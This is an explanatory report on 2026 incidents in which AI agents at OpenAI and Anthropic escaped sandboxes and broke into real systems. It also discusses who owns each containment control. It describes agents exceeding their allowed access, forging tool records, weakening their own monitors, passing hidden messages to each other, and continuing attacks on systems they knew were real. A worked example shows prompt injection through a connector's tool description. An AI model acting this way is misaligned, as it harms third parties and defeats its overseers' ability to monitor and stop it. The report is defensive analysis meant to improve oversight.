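OpenAI had separate limits on where an agent could connect, which other agents it could talk to and what software its containers ran, but Artifactory undermined all three. It gave agents a way to reach the internet and a place to leave messages for each other. Agents also replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory with their own, which could have put their code into other containers, though OpenAI found no evidence that anyone ran the replacement.

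The same infrastructure also exposed the systems used to supervise agents. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The false tool records point to a similar problem, because an agent that breaks out of its container can also tamper with the evidence a monitor relies on. In October, The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported two more cases in which agents weakened the monitoring of their own work.

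Still, separate layers did help where they were independent of each other. The outbound filter blocked the direct connection on 9 July because it didn't depend on the virtual machine that the agent had taken over. The incident doesn't undermine the case for using layers, but the number of layers is a poor guide to how well they protect a system, and somebody has to trace what each one depends on.

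### The redesign and its first failures

OpenAI's plan follows that reasoning. The company now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Separate layers at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster restrict network access, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own limits. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that workloads can still reach, and it removed Artifactory from this environment. It will regularly use its own models to attack the set-up and check that the limits still hold. It also now requires reasoning monitors for evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

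Less than a month after OpenAI published this plan, another agent escaped. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, an internal model had to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool returned nothing useful. On 20 September, the model gained limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates domain names into network addresses, and sent questions to a public chatbot.

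The agent again got out through a shared service, this time because the service was misconfigured. Supervision worked better than in July. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the automatic stop failed, and the agent kept running until someone cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. This incident is more informative than the retrospective tests because OpenAI's monitors were dealing with something nobody had seen before.

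OpenAI has since blocked that route at two independent layers and moved frontier training and most evaluations off the live internet. Agents now browse an "offline world" of stored web pages. The environment still has some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments.

OpenAI also gave teams of its most capable agents the code and configuration of isolated copies of its infrastructure and told them to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. They had far more information than an ordinary agent would, and OpenAI could fix what they found before resuming training. Even so, they got through the kind of isolation that Anthropic rates as strongest. Diario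 TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

More cases followed in November. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that another internal model had tried to get past its network limits. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

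These reports can't show how often boundaries fail, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents there have been. California sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation, untested in court, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27.

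### Could a score make sandboxes comparable?

OpenAI called its July environment isolated, and it uses the same word for the new one. A shared scale might show how much had changed. The TechRadar article examines one candidate, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public project from March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: computing, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and observability. Each layer gets a strength score:

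- 0: nothing enforces the limit
- 1: the agent's program can ignore the limit
- 2: software enforces the limit and the program can't bypass it, but an operator could change it
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can undo it while the program runs
- 4: the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox

The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Coder's chief executive tried to apply this test to the July incident using public statements, but mostly could not. He estimated scores of 2 for the network and 0 or 1 for credentials, but the public accounts he used did not cover the file boundary. A standard form would at least make such gaps visible and show customers what to ask.

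The scores are less convincing as a measure of safety. The network boundary that the agents got through has a score of 2, which passes the taxonomy's threshold. The scale describes how firmly a boundary enforces a rule but leaves out what a permitted service can do once an agent reaches it. Cowork's original proxy had the same gap.

The taxonomy also advises companies to combine products and count the highest score at each layer. Counting this way could overstate protection if the products share a login or a package service, because a flaw in either might disable several layers at once.

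The article itself identifies two omissions. The taxonomy does not cover what happens after containment fails, and the observability score reflects whether logs exist and resist tampering, not how soon a person hears about a problem. In September, the important figures were the time to detection, 15 minutes, and the time to a stop, two and a half hours, but neither would have affected the score.

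Nearly all the scores published for the project's 26 products come from documentation. The project supplies a program that can check a real sandbox, which would make the scores more reliable, but a fixed set of checks can't reproduce an agent searching for new flaws. To compare how well two sandboxes withstand such a search, developers would have to attack both with equally capable models, the same computing budget and the same knowledge of the configuration, then publish how far the models got and how long it took someone to stop them. OpenAI's October exercise is a start, but its results will be hard to interpret until other developers run the same test and outsiders check the fixes.

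## Who owns each layer inside an organisation

In OpenAI's September escape, the monitoring worked but the automatic stop failed, so the agent kept running until somebody cancelled the run by hand. One team might build the monitor, another might read its alerts, and a third might decide whether to cancel a run. If a company says only that somebody "owns" monitoring, it hasn't settled which team has to act.

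Owning a control can mean any of five duties. For a proxy that decides which websites an agent can reach, the first duty is building and maintaining the proxy. The second is approving exceptions, such as a new domain on the allowlist, and the third is watching the traffic for signs of trouble. The fourth is holding the authority to stop the agent by cutting its connection or ending the run. The fifth is answering for failures by explaining what went wrong and getting it fixed. The team with the fifth duty is the control owner.

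In a company of ten people, one engineer may have all five duties. Larger companies can divide them, but some divisions work badly. An engineer who approves exceptions to her own sandbox will be tempted to grant the ones that help her finish on time. An analyst who reads alerts but can't stop anything has to find a manager who can, possibly in the middle of the night.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

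OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI's technical report doesn't name the team or say whom the team told.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep in the research environment: a program was probing many network ports to find open ones. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

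On 5 July, while restoring Artifactory after its outage, responders found an administrator account that agents had created and plugins that let the agents run commands. OpenAI says the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI's blog post explains this gap by contrasting the leaders with the team that saw the activity in May. The June finding, which the post omits, makes the gap harder to explain. OpenAI's own responders had identified the message board eight days before the July response, so the leaders missed information from inside the response process as well as from another team.

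The missing information probably affected the repair. Rebuilding Artifactory was a sensible response to a compromised server, and it happened to wipe the message board. But the research model had trained during the weeks when the board was available, and a new server couldn't change what the model had learned. Its agents soon set up another board. A security responder who saw only a hacked server had little reason to expect this, though somebody who worked on training might have predicted it.

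It isn't clear why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's postmortem contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The staff may have thought that probing the network was normal in a hacking test, or they may have doubted their authority to stop an expensive evaluation. Better training would help with the first problem, but the second needs a clear rule about who can stop a run.

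Other warnings did reach people with authority. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed.

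The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper has seen the messages. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. If the account is right, a better way to pass warnings upwards would not have been enough, because the executives received this warning and decided not to act on it.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping and restarting

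The last part of OpenAI's plan is to centralise its incident response. The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it is adding a protocol for misalignment, when a model acts against what its developers intended. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always look like an ordinary security or safety incident, so the response may need people from alignment, safety, security and model training.

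The protocol will set out which behaviour staff must escalate and how severe each kind is. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. The activity the internal team saw in May seems to fit both. The protocol also covers what employees notice themselves, which matters because OpenAI's account of the May activity doesn't mention an automated alert.

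OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who makes the main decisions. These include pausing or ending a run, isolating systems, telling affected outsiders and approving a restart. OpenAI's blog post presents clearer rules on these matters as a step the company has already taken, but the technical report published the same day mostly describes them in the future tense. Neither document names the roles that will hold these powers.

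At OpenAI, an automated system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor that reads a model's reasoning finds something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Anyone paged may end the experiment. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

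In June, the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have continued only if somebody could show that the alert was wrong. The June responders couldn't have shown that, since they had confirmed that the port sweep was real and identified the agents behind it.

It is less certain that the rule would have applied to them, because OpenAI describes the 30-minute deadline as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. The term "false positive" also leaves room for judgement. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, so a tired responder might dismiss an accurate alert because the behaviour seemed normal for the test.

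Thirty minutes is a reasonable limit for some attacks but far too long for others. If paging the responders took 30 minutes and they then used their full 30 minutes, an agent could run for an hour after the monitor detected it. In July, the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so pausing them after an hour could have prevented much of the damage, but an hour is too late to stop an agent from uploading a password file in its first minute.

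Anthropic has a faster rule for its own tests, which doesn't wait for a person to respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. A false alarm therefore also ends the test run. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

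Responders also need to be able to stop every workload involved. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff ended six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents were using for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the research model's family, but OpenAI later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Somebody therefore has to keep a list of what is running and where. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task.

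Restarting agents needs at least as much care as stopping them. The July evaluations resumed before OpenAI understood what its agents had been doing, and the agents soon escaped again. OpenAI now decides on restarts one workload at a time, and after the incident it didn't automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests. The leaders in July didn't know everything that earlier responders had found, and the person who approves a restart needs that information.

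### Three ways to divide the duties

One arrangement gives a central security team control of the boundaries. Anthropic did something close to this in 2026, although it did not describe the changes until 31 August. In early April, its security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

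Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to model weights or customer data. It also retired some shared internal services, the kind of system that undermined OpenAI's isolation.

Anthropic says that its central effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and Claude models got into real computer systems from one such evaluation environment. A central team can order the whole company to fix the problems it knows about, but it may not know how every group uses agents. Anthropic doesn't explain who maintains the new controls now that most of the borrowed engineers have gone back to their products.

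OpenAI also moved engineers to security work, but under a product executive. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express and based partly on unnamed sources, says that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems. In August he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security infrastructure. Employees told the New York Times that Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

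In another arrangement, a platform team builds a safe set-up once and every product team gets it by default. Parts of this exist. OpenAI's managed settings stop its staff from giving Codex full access to their computers. Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with protections weaker than its new ones. For Cowork, Anthropic says administrators should set a boundary that is always on. These examples don't show that a platform team is responsible for the defaults, so the full arrangement is an option for companies to consider rather than either laboratory's stated policy.

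Safe defaults protect a product team that never thinks about security. They also spread mistakes widely, as OpenAI's shared Artifactory login did.

A company can also let each builder own its layer but put all the builders under a common incident command, a person or team that can direct them when something goes wrong. OpenAI seems to have had something like this builder ownership. Three people told Reuters that employees often modified the company's sandboxes and other internal tools without always testing the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The new incident protocol would add the common command, but OpenAI has not yet shown the two working together.

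Anthropic's training environments are a better-documented case of builders who own their work and must pass a shared check. These environments contain the tasks a model practises on, and each has an owner. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing them faster than its reviewers could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month. The owners tested and repaired their environments while other teams rebuilt the shared system, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before returning to training.

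The builders had a process to follow, and the reviews flagged more than 10% of the environments. But in some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed a flag as a false positive, in effect granting an exception, so a faulty environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a similar weakness, because it also lets work continue once somebody calls the alert false.

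### The duties, layer by layer

The table combines parts of all three arrangements and does not show any one company's structure. A "responder" is anyone on call with authority to act on a severe alert. A small company would give several of the jobs in the table to the same person.

| Layer | Builds it | Approves exceptions | Watches it | Stops the agent | Answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
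| Sandbox | Platform team | Security team | Security analysts | Responder ends the run | Security team |
| Egress | Platform team | Security team, after asking someone who knows the service | Security analysts | Responder cuts the connection | Security team |
| Credentials | Identity team | Identity team, with the owner of the system the credential opens | Identity team | Responder revokes the token | Identity team |
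| Tool permissions | Product team | Security team, with the owner of the data | Product team | Responder disables the tool | Product team |
| Classifiers | Safety team | Head of safety | Safety team, by checking samples of allowed actions | Classifier blocks the action, then a responder decides on the run | Safety team |
| Monitoring | Security and safety teams | Head of security | Testers who stage incidents | Responder pauses any run the monitor can't see | Security team |
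| Emergency stop | Platform team | Head of incident response | Responders, through regular drills | Any responder, or software if nobody answers | Head of incident response |

For most layers, the team accountable for failures can also refuse exceptions. Otherwise it would be blamed for risks that another team accepted. Responsibility for tool permissions is split. Security approves exceptions, but the product team is accountable for failures because it chose the tools and can remove one without asking anyone.

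Someone should be responsible for checking that monitoring works, because a failed monitor can look much like a day without incidents. Software now also does much of the initial review of alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems at OpenAI triage almost all initial security alerts before analysts see them, while people still make the high-impact decisions. If the software wrongly dismisses an alert, it may never reach the person who should decide what to do. Somebody should therefore review a sample of the dismissed alerts and occasionally stage an incident to see whether it reaches an analyst.

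Descriptions of what teams work on settle few of these questions. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* mention a Safeguards team that tests policy topics with outside experts, and Anthropic describes its Alignment researchers as working on evaluation and oversight. An employee can learn from this whom to ask about a subject, but not who can cancel a training run outside working hours.

The table also assumes that one team can find out what another has seen. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for an "eyes on everything" state, in which central records cover all critical AI development activities and AI systems search those records for problems. Such records might have let OpenAI's leaders find out in July what colleagues had noticed in May and June, if somebody had thought to look or the software had linked the events.

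The roadmap says that many of its goals require people to coordinate across departments and reporting lines, and Anthropic publishes target dates partly to push them to do so. In May 2026, however, Anthropic delayed the first phase of one security project from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on another security goal.

### A request for one more domain

Suppose a furniture shop has an agent that answers complaints about late deliveries. Customers want to know where their parcels are, so the product team asks security to add the courier's domain to the agent's allowlist. The team knows that the agent has to send a tracking number and read back a status a few hundred times a day.

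Someone in the logistics department knows that the domain also accepts uploads, because she set up the shop's account with the courier and has used the domain to send photographs and documents for damage claims. Anyone with a courier account can do this. The product team has never filed a damage claim, so it has no reason to mention uploads in its request.

If nobody asks her, the security reviewer sees a well-known courier and a sensible reason, and approves the domain. A stranger can then send a complaint containing hidden instructions and a key to the stranger's own courier account. The agent might follow the instructions and file a "damage claim" that contains other customers' names, addresses and orders. Files left Cowork in much the same way.

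Without the product team, the reviewer and the logistics expert would see an upload route and might refuse the courier's domain altogether. The product team would still have customers waiting, so it might give the agent a general web search tool that somebody approved months ago for another purpose. That tool could expose more than the courier's domain would have.

If all three talk, they may find that the agent doesn't need the domain. The platform team could build a small relay that accepts a tracking number, checks its format, requests the status from the courier using the shop's own key, and returns only that status. The allowlist would then contain the relay instead of the courier, and the agent couldn't upload a file.

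The other duties are also easier to assign once the need is this clear. The security team approves the relay for six months, then reviews it in case the courier has changed its service. Analysts know that a normal request is a few dozen characters long, so one of several megabytes should trigger an alert. A responder can switch the relay off, and the agent can tell customers to phone the courier until the relay is back on. The security team is accountable if customer data still leaks.

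The drawback is that the relay might take a week, while adding a domain takes five minutes. A company can't hold three-way discussions about every request, so it makes sense to reserve them for destinations that accept uploads, fetch other addresses or connect to internal systems. Somebody still has to find out which destinations those are, and the product team's form won't include that information unless it has a question about it.

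### Independence, speed and local knowledge

The main argument for having someone outside the product team approve exceptions is that a team with a launch date has a reason to prefer the quickest option. Executives can be under the same pressure. If the New York Times account is right, the people who rejected more monitoring at OpenAI were also trying to release models on time. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express.

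OpenAI reportedly put a product executive, Sottiaux, in charge of security. He could reassign a quarter of the production engineers, which a security chief might have had to negotiate for. But he also oversees the products those engineers would otherwise be building, so he has to balance security against product work himself. Anthropic put its security team in charge of its effort, which seems safer as long as the company's leaders back the team when it delays a product.

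Independent reviewers have weaknesses too. They may not understand what they are reviewing, as seems to have happened in OpenAI's July response, or they may overlook a whole area of work, as Anthropic's security effort did with evaluations. They can also fall behind, as Anthropic's reviewers did when the number of training environments grew, and a long queue gives them a motive to approve things without checking them properly.

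The case for independence is stronger for some duties than for others. People who know the work should build the controls, since they know what the agent needs and what will break. Stopping an agent has to be fast, so any responder should be able to do it without asking permission. Deadlines are most likely to distort decisions about approving exceptions and restarts, which can usually wait a day. Those decisions should go to someone who won't miss a target by saying no, but who has to consult the builders first.

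This makes it easier to stop work than to restart it. OpenAI says its pauses and security work after July came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A responder who halts an expensive run over a false alarm will have to explain that to colleagues, and if they make it unpleasant enough, she may hesitate next time. The 30-minute rule, which she can cite, gives her some protection.

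Senior bodies can provide another kind of independence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security independently of management. Both have reviewed the company's investigation and its fixes. They are well placed to ask why evaluations ran without reasoning monitors, but they can't be expected to judge an alert within half an hour.

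Outsiders can test the controls without worrying about a release date. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. But an outsider's finding helps only if it reaches an employee responsible for fixing the flaw. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. According to DT Next, the report sat in OpenAI's official bug programme until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

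## How responsibility divides between model provider, cloud platform, customer and contractor

Most companies that use agents neither train the model nor own the computers it runs on. They share the work of building, approving, watching and stopping each control with their suppliers. No single manager can settle who does what across several companies, so that takes a contract, and the people who wrote it may not have had agents in mind.

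### Shared responsibility before and after agents

Cloud companies and their customers divide responsibility for security under the shared-responsibility model. The cloud company secures its buildings, its machines and the software that keeps one customer's virtual machines apart from another's. The customer secures what it puts there, including its data, passwords and network settings. The cloud company is therefore responsible if an intruder gets from one customer's virtual machine into another's, while a customer that leaves a folder of invoices open to the public is responsible for that failure. The division depends on the product. With a hosted database, for example, the cloud company also installs updates, but the customer still decides who can read the tables.

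This division of responsibility works best when the model behaves the same way from week to week, which a hosted model may not do. The provider can retire a version, and an agent that used to give up at a blocked command may start looking for a way around it when it runs on the replacement. The customer can then blame the provider for changing the model's behaviour, and the provider can blame the customer for granting the access.

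An agent may use a remote connector, a tool that runs on another company's servers, and that company may have no contract with the model's provider. If the customer buys the model through a cloud platform, the platform adds its own controls. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models, describes how this works on Google's Vertex AI, which sells access to Anthropic's Claude as well as Google's own models. Google checks images sent to Claude for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters. It can also log requests to Claude and the responses in a table the customer owns, but only if the customer connects through a single region. A customer that uses Google's global connection doesn't get this log, and might discover that only after an incident.

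### What four vendors supply

Ansari used vendor documents dated 22 May 2026 to compare OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running models from several companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | An isolated environment with files, a shell and packages | Tool formats and a sample container, which the customer runs | Access rules; the customer builds the sandbox | Network perimeter controls and a sandbox for running code |
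| Tool permissions | Format checks, with optional approval steps | Format checks, with injection classifiers and confirmation steps for computer use | Defined groups of actions, with permissions set through AWS's identity system | Format checks, with signatures on tool calls in newer models |
| Classifiers | A free moderation service that the customer's software has to call | Enforcement of Anthropic's usage policy on its own servers | A paid service that the customer configures | Adjustable thresholds for four kinds of harm, plus some fixed filters |

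Ansari concludes that only OpenAI offers developers a sandbox as a service of its own, while the other vendors advise customers on building one. His own evidence makes this doubtful, because it includes a Google quota of 1,000 code executions a minute in sandboxes on Vertex AI. He also examined AWS in less depth than the other three. Who provides the sandbox also depends on the product. Anthropic runs sandboxes for finished products such as claude.ai and Cowork's cloud sessions, but developers who build an agent with its Bash tool have to supply the environment where its commands run.

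The vendors' tool permissions mostly check the format of a call, so a well-formed email to an attacker can pass, as in the Progent example. The customer still has to write the rule that limits whom the agent may email.

The classifiers differ in who has to activate them. OpenAI's moderation service runs only when the customer's software calls it. Anthropic's enforcement runs whether or not the customer asks for it, but Ansari describes it as opaque. A company that moves an agent from one vendor to another may therefore lose a filter without noticing. Ansari adds that a regulator requiring "output filtering" would have to specify which design it meant.

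Ansari gives all the controls in the table his highest readiness rating, which means a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. The rating doesn't show that a control works well. He rates filters as inadequate against a moderately capable company that wants to avoid them, because a company that hosts a model itself can switch them off. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, can also remove a model's safety training. A sandbox outside the model still works after fine-tuning, but the customer can no longer rely on the provider's tests of how the model behaves.

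Vendors can also cut customers off. Anthropic's usage policy describes slowing, then suspending, then ending a customer's access. This protects the public from a customer who misuses the model, but it is a crude way to stop one faulty agent because it may halt all the customer's other work, so the customer needs its own way to stop a single agent.

### A connector that changes after approval

Anthropic points out that a company can read the code of a tool it installs locally, pin the version and know that the tool won't change. Pinning means recording exactly which copy the company approved, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that the installer rejects any other copy. With a remote tool, the company never has the file. It sends requests to a server, whose operator can replace the code between requests without changing the address or login.

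A pinned local tool might still download other packages while it runs or pass its requests to a remote service, in which case the fingerprint covers only part of the code involved. A pinned tool also misses security fixes until somebody approves a new version. Pinning doesn't protect against malicious data that a tool fetches, either. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check but still loads a poisoned project description into the model's context.

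Suppose a law firm has an agent that checks whether prospective clients' companies exist. The firm buys a hosted model through a cloud platform and approves a remote connector from a small data company. The connector has one function, which takes a company's name and returns its address and directors.

Three months later, the data company changes the function's description to instruct the agent to include any background notes "for better matching". The harness fetches the description from the connector's server, as harnesses that use MCP normally do, and puts it in the model's context. The model follows the instruction and starts sending confidential notes about clients. The allowlist permits the connection because the domain hasn't changed. The token is valid, and the call has the format that the server specifies.

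An intruder who took over the data company's server could make the same change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

| Party | Could prevent the harm by | Could detect it by | Could stop it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data company | Announcing changes and keeping the old version available | Noticing notes in requests that should hold only names | Withdrawing the change and deleting the notes |
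| Model provider | Training the model to distrust such requests, and reviewing connectors it lists | Running a classifier on tool descriptions and calls | Removing the connector from its list |
| Cloud platform, if it relays tool calls | Holding back descriptions that differ from the approved one | Logging the calls | Blocking the connector |
| Law firm | Sending only the company's name, whatever the description asks for | Comparing descriptions and flagging long requests | Disconnecting the connector and revoking its token |

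The law firm can prevent the harm most dependably by putting a relay like the furniture shop's in front of the connector, so that only the company's name gets through. The model provider can't easily do this because it doesn't know that this connector should never receive notes. Another customer might find a tool that requests background notes useful.

Automatic checks also catch changes much sooner than scheduled reviews. If the firm reviews its connectors every 90 days and the change comes at a random time, the changed connector will run for 45 days on average before anyone reviews it. At 40 requests a day, that's 1,800 requests. Software that compares the description with the approved copy at every connection can catch the change before the first request. The firm would want its own logs to work out afterwards whose notes had left. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring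 logs for 30 days by default, which would be too short here.

But if the data company leaves the description unchanged and starts selling a list of every company the firm looks up, the firm, the platform and the model provider have nothing to compare, because the change is inside a server they can't see. The firm can only decide beforehand which names it is willing to reveal, and rely on its contract.

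Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises customers to treat any others as untrusted. It suggests first testing an unfamiliar tool on fake data, in an environment where the tool can do little damage. The test is worth doing, but it shows only how the tool behaved at the time.

### Test environments that reached real companies

A customer can also hire a contractor to build the sandbox. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used Irregular, a security company that tests how well models can hack. In the summer of 2026, all three said that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests and got into real systems.

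Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that in six of them, Claude had broken into systems belonging to three real organisations. Like OpenAI's ExploitGym tasks, the runs were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but didn't tell it which systems were off limits.

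In four runs, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, found the real one, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. It realised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company, and Mythos used credentials it stole there to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

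Anthropic writes that a "misunderstanding" with Irregular left internet access available, but elsewhere in the same post it blames a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. If the companies had different ideas of what the environment should allow, a clearer specification might have prevented the breaches. A test of the network would have revealed a misconfiguration. Anthropic doesn't say in the post who configured the network or what the companies had agreed.

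OpenAI describes a very similar case in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. OpenAI says Irregular was running exercises that were "intended to be isolated from the internet", but a misconfiguration connected them. There too, a fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. OpenAI attributes the fault to the testing environment and, in the passage Willison quotes, doesn't mention a misunderstanding.

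Irregular told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but would not say whether the issue had affected other clients. About a week later, Irregular published its own findings. The company blamed human oversight and argued that a full test of a model's hacking ability requires internet access, according to Johnson (2026) in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Some people at Irregular may have thought the access was intentional, which would fit Anthropic's reference to a misunderstanding, but this is a guess.

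The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the findings added nothing to earlier disclosures and gave no total number of incidents. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it timed the post so that it and some of the others involved could finish their own disclosures, and promises a paper on standards for internet access during tests.

By September, Anthropic's later review had found a fourth evaluation that reached the open internet, and all four came from the same partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The partner is presumably Irregular, since Anthropic had already named it in connection with the first three.

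Either company could have found the problem. Anthropic says that both could have read transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and watch the logs live. The simplest check is to try to reach an outside address from the sandbox before the test starts. Irregular could also have given its fictional companies domain names ending in .test, which internet naming authorities reserve so that it never leads to a public website.

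Anthropic had an extra reason to check the environment that Irregular had built. It had turned off its usual classifiers and monitors for these tests, so containment depended on that environment. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. A company that removes its own safeguards because a contractor has others should first check that the contractor's safeguards work.

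The breaches took longer to find than to report. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July. It stopped its cyber evaluations that day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the breaches. Irregular's other clients relied on Irregular to learn of the fault and warn them.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good rule for a client. Anthropic chose the contractor and switched off the safeguards, and the organisations its models broke into had not consented. The rule doesn't settle who should pay for the damage, and Martin lists legal liability among the open questions.

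### What guidance and law assign to whom

Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the Australian guidance. One of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Following the guidance is voluntary.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address developers, vendors and operators according to the stage of work:

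- Designing is for developers, who should build in points where people can intervene and give each agent its own cryptographic identity.
- Developing is for developers and vendors. They should keep a registry of third-party components and limit agents to approved tools and versions, which they check regularly.
- Deploying is for vendors and operators, who should write down who owns each risk and who is legally accountable. Agents should by default stop and ask a person when in doubt.
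- Operating is also for vendors and operators. They should monitor what agents do and require a person's approval for high-impact actions.

The agencies don't assign any stage to operators alone, so a customer and its vendor could each think the advice on defaults or monitoring is meant for the other. The list of approved tools is for developers and vendors, though the agencies suggest that operators consult it when choosing an agent. But the law firm in the example added its connector after buying the agent, so for that connector it was doing a developer's work and needed a developer's checks. Companies such as Irregular, which run tests for others, don't clearly belong to any of the three groups.

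The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few developers seem to follow this advice, and Anthropic routinely gives Claude far more access than it allows. In an appendix to the guidance, the agencies go further and tell owners to use only components they fully understand. Taken literally, that would rule out every hosted language model, because even the provider can't fully predict how it will behave.

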